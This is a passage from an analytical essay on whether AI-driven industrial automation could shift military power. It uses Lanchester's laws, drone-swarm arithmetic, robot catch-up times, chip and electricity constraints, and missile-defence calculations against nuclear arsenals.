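Biddle found that having the larger economy, population or army predicted the winners of past wars little better than a coin toss. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the ratio of two countries' CINC scores predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. When they used machine learning to combine CINC's six components more flexibly, they predicted outcomes about ten times as well, so the components contain useful information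 that a simple average loses. Beckley reports that his own index predicts winners more often than GDP or CINC.

These tests are weaker evidence against production than they appear. Most disputes end without serious fighting, so factories have no time to affect the outcome. States that expect to lose also tend to give way before a war starts, so the record leaves out many of the wars whose outcomes would have been easiest to predict. Even so, manufacturing capacity is not a good general measure of military power. The United States had vastly more industry than North Vietnam or the Taliban but did not achieve its aims against either.

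Simple rules about numbers describe battles no better than they describe wars. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, checked a rule from a 1958 US Army manual against battles fought before the First World War. Under the rule, an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one should suffer a third of the defender's casualties. The institute found little sign of this pattern.

### Outnumbered two to one

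Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Suppose 100 drones fight 200, and each of the 200 has an effectiveness of 1. The larger force has a strength of

1 × 200² = 40,000.

The smaller force matches the larger force's strength of 40,000 only if each of its 100 drones has an effectiveness of 4, because 4 × 100² = 40,000. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), a fourfold advantage only produces a stalemate, in which both sides destroy each other. With a fivefold advantage, the smaller force would win with about 45 drones left.

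The square law holds only if every unit can attack any enemy unit, and a smaller force can break that condition by splitting its enemy. MacKay shows that splitting an enemy into N equal groups and fighting them one after another divides the enemy's strength by N. If the 100 drones fought the 200 as two separate groups of 100, each of the 100 would need to be only twice as effective as an enemy drone for a draw. Unaimed fire also breaks the law. Gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets hit more when more enemies are in it, so a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than their square. MacKay gets a similar result when a few very effective units face a crowd that cannot use all its weapons at once.

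A more general version replaces the square with an exponent that researchers can fit to past battles. The table shows how many times as effective the smaller side's units must be to force a draw.

| Exponent | Outnumbered 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 1 (linear law) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5 |

The exponent of 0.7 comes from an analysis, cited by MacKay, of many battles. Other studies found very different values for different battles, so nobody can use the formula to predict the next battle. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites a finding that doubling an attacking force in historical land battles raised its casualties by about 60 percent. Under the square law, casualties should fall. Against 60 equally effective defenders who fight to the last, 120 attackers would lose 16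 and 240 would lose only eight.

Drone swarms could come closer to Lanchester's conditions than armies did, since drones that share what they see could all attack the same target. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated one swarm attacking a valuable target and another defending it, varying the number of drones and the range and firing rate of their weapons. The simulations had sharp thresholds between success and failure that were hard to predict by simple calculation. The researchers have not yet checked these results against real drones.

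A one-way attack drone can destroy at most one target, so the number of hits is the number of drones launched times the share that hit. A side with half as many drones needs only twice the hit rate to do the same damage. Quality and quantity therefore matter equally for these drones, which now cause most casualties in Ukraine.

### Could a lead in AI make up for fewer factories?

Suppose one country has R times the industry of another, and the smaller one automates first. If its output doubles every T years while its rival stands still, it needs a head start of

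T × log₂ R

years to catch up. If the larger country starts with ten times the robots and output doubles yearly, the smaller one needs 3.3 years, because ten is 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Rival starts 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 years | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 months | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

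China has about five times as many industrial robots at work as the United States. If the United States doubled its stock every year, it would need a head start of 2.3 years to catch up. A real rival would keep growing during that time. If the larger country's stock grew by 16 percent a year, as China's does now, closing a tenfold gap would take 4.2 years instead of 3.3.

Assuming steady yearly doubling overstates growth in the early years. At the slower pace in Binder's simulation of the American economy, a tenfold gap in general industry would take about eight years to close. A gap in robots alone could close sooner, because Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. China's two million industrial robots would then be a minor asset, but its machine tools, power stations and parts makers would be much harder to match.

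Starting early helps far more than growing slightly faster. If both countries started together and the smaller one doubled its output every ten months instead of every twelve, it would need almost 17 years to overcome a tenfold gap. This would change if AI invented new ways of making things. Forethought thinks a country that led a fast industrial explosion could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. If that country's output doubled every week, which Forethought considers eventually possible, it would close a tenfold gap in just over three weeks.

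Better AI could also make each weapon more effective. In 1945 the German Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, according to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report by Burdette and colleagues. They suggest this may be about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get against a capable rival. Under the square law, a ninefold advantage in quality offsets a threefold disadvantage in numbers, which would cut the head start needed against ten times as many robots from 3.3 years to 1.7. Under the linear law, it would offset almost all of the tenfold gap and cut the head start needed to about two months.

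Nobody knows whether a limit inferred from piloted aircraft would apply to superhuman AI. One reason to expect limits, according to the RAND team, is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. A side with weaker AI could hide its real forces among thousands of cheap decoys, and the side with more factories could build more decoys.

A head start in AI may be hard to keep. A rival could steal the software or develop its own within months, while copying an industrial base takes years. If output doubles every year, a six-month lead adds only 41 percent to output. A lead in AI is therefore most useful to a country that already has a large industry to automate, as the United States does.

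### Chips, energy and weapon design

A robot without a computer to control it adds nothing to output, so

working robots = min(robot bodies, computing power / computing power per robot).

A country with 100 million robot bodies but only enough computing power to control 20 million could put only 20 million skilled robots to work. This shortage would not show up in figures for steel output or manufacturing value added. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines needed to print them. In the first few years of automation, access to these two companies could matter more than total factory output.

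Chips are a less certain limit over the long run. Engineers keep reducing the computing power a given task needs, and a robot that repeats one motion needs very little. Chips are also small and last for years, so a country could stockpile them before a war. A war over Taiwan might cut off both sides from new chips, and then each side's existing stock would matter most.

Electricity output would be a better single measure of latent power in an automated economy than steel output, though it doesn't show whether a country uses the electricity to make missiles or smelt aluminium. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, 2.3 times the United States' 4,400 or so. At the pace of Binder's simulation, the United States would need four to five years to close that gap, even if China built nothing.

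A better weapon design can add as much military power as many new factories. In Ukraine, software that steers FPV drones through jamming has raised their hit rate about fivefold, which is worth as much as building five times as many drones. But the enemy soon adapts to the design or copies it, while a chemical plant stays useful for decades.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons do more than anything else to make a country's security independent of its industry. North Korea has a tiny economy and, by SIPRI's estimate, about 50 warheads, yet its neighbours have to treat invading it as close to unthinkable. NATO's combined economy is more than 20 times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, but its members arm Ukraine and have not sent their own armies to fight, largely for fear of nuclear escalation.

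Nuclear weapons limit what a robot army could achieve. It might defeat a nuclear state's forces abroad, but trying to conquer the state could bring nuclear retaliation, however many drones the attacker had. Production still matters in wars that stop short of conquering a nuclear state. Neither Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 nor Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region in 2024 drew a nuclear response. A war over Taiwan could also stay conventional, and each side's manufacturing capacity would then determine how long it could keep fighting.

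An industrial explosion might remove the cap by making missile defence cheap. Suppose each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of stopping a warhead. SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025. If a defender fired k interceptors at each one, the expected number to get through would be

600 × 0.4^k.

Firing seven interceptors at each of 600 warheads, or 4,200 in all, brings the expected number of warheads that get through to just below one. With twelve per warhead, or 7,200 in all, the chance that any warhead gets through falls to about 1 percent. An economy able to build millions of robots could easily afford that many interceptors.

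The calculation fails if the interceptors share a weakness. If there were a 5 percent chance that decoys or a cyberattack would defeat the whole system, building more interceptors of the same kind would not reduce that chance. An enemy could also switch to submarines close to shore, low-flying cruise missiles or smuggled bombs. The defender would have to trust a system that nobody had tested against a full attack. A nuclear state that saw a rival building such a system would also have a reason to act before the system was ready.
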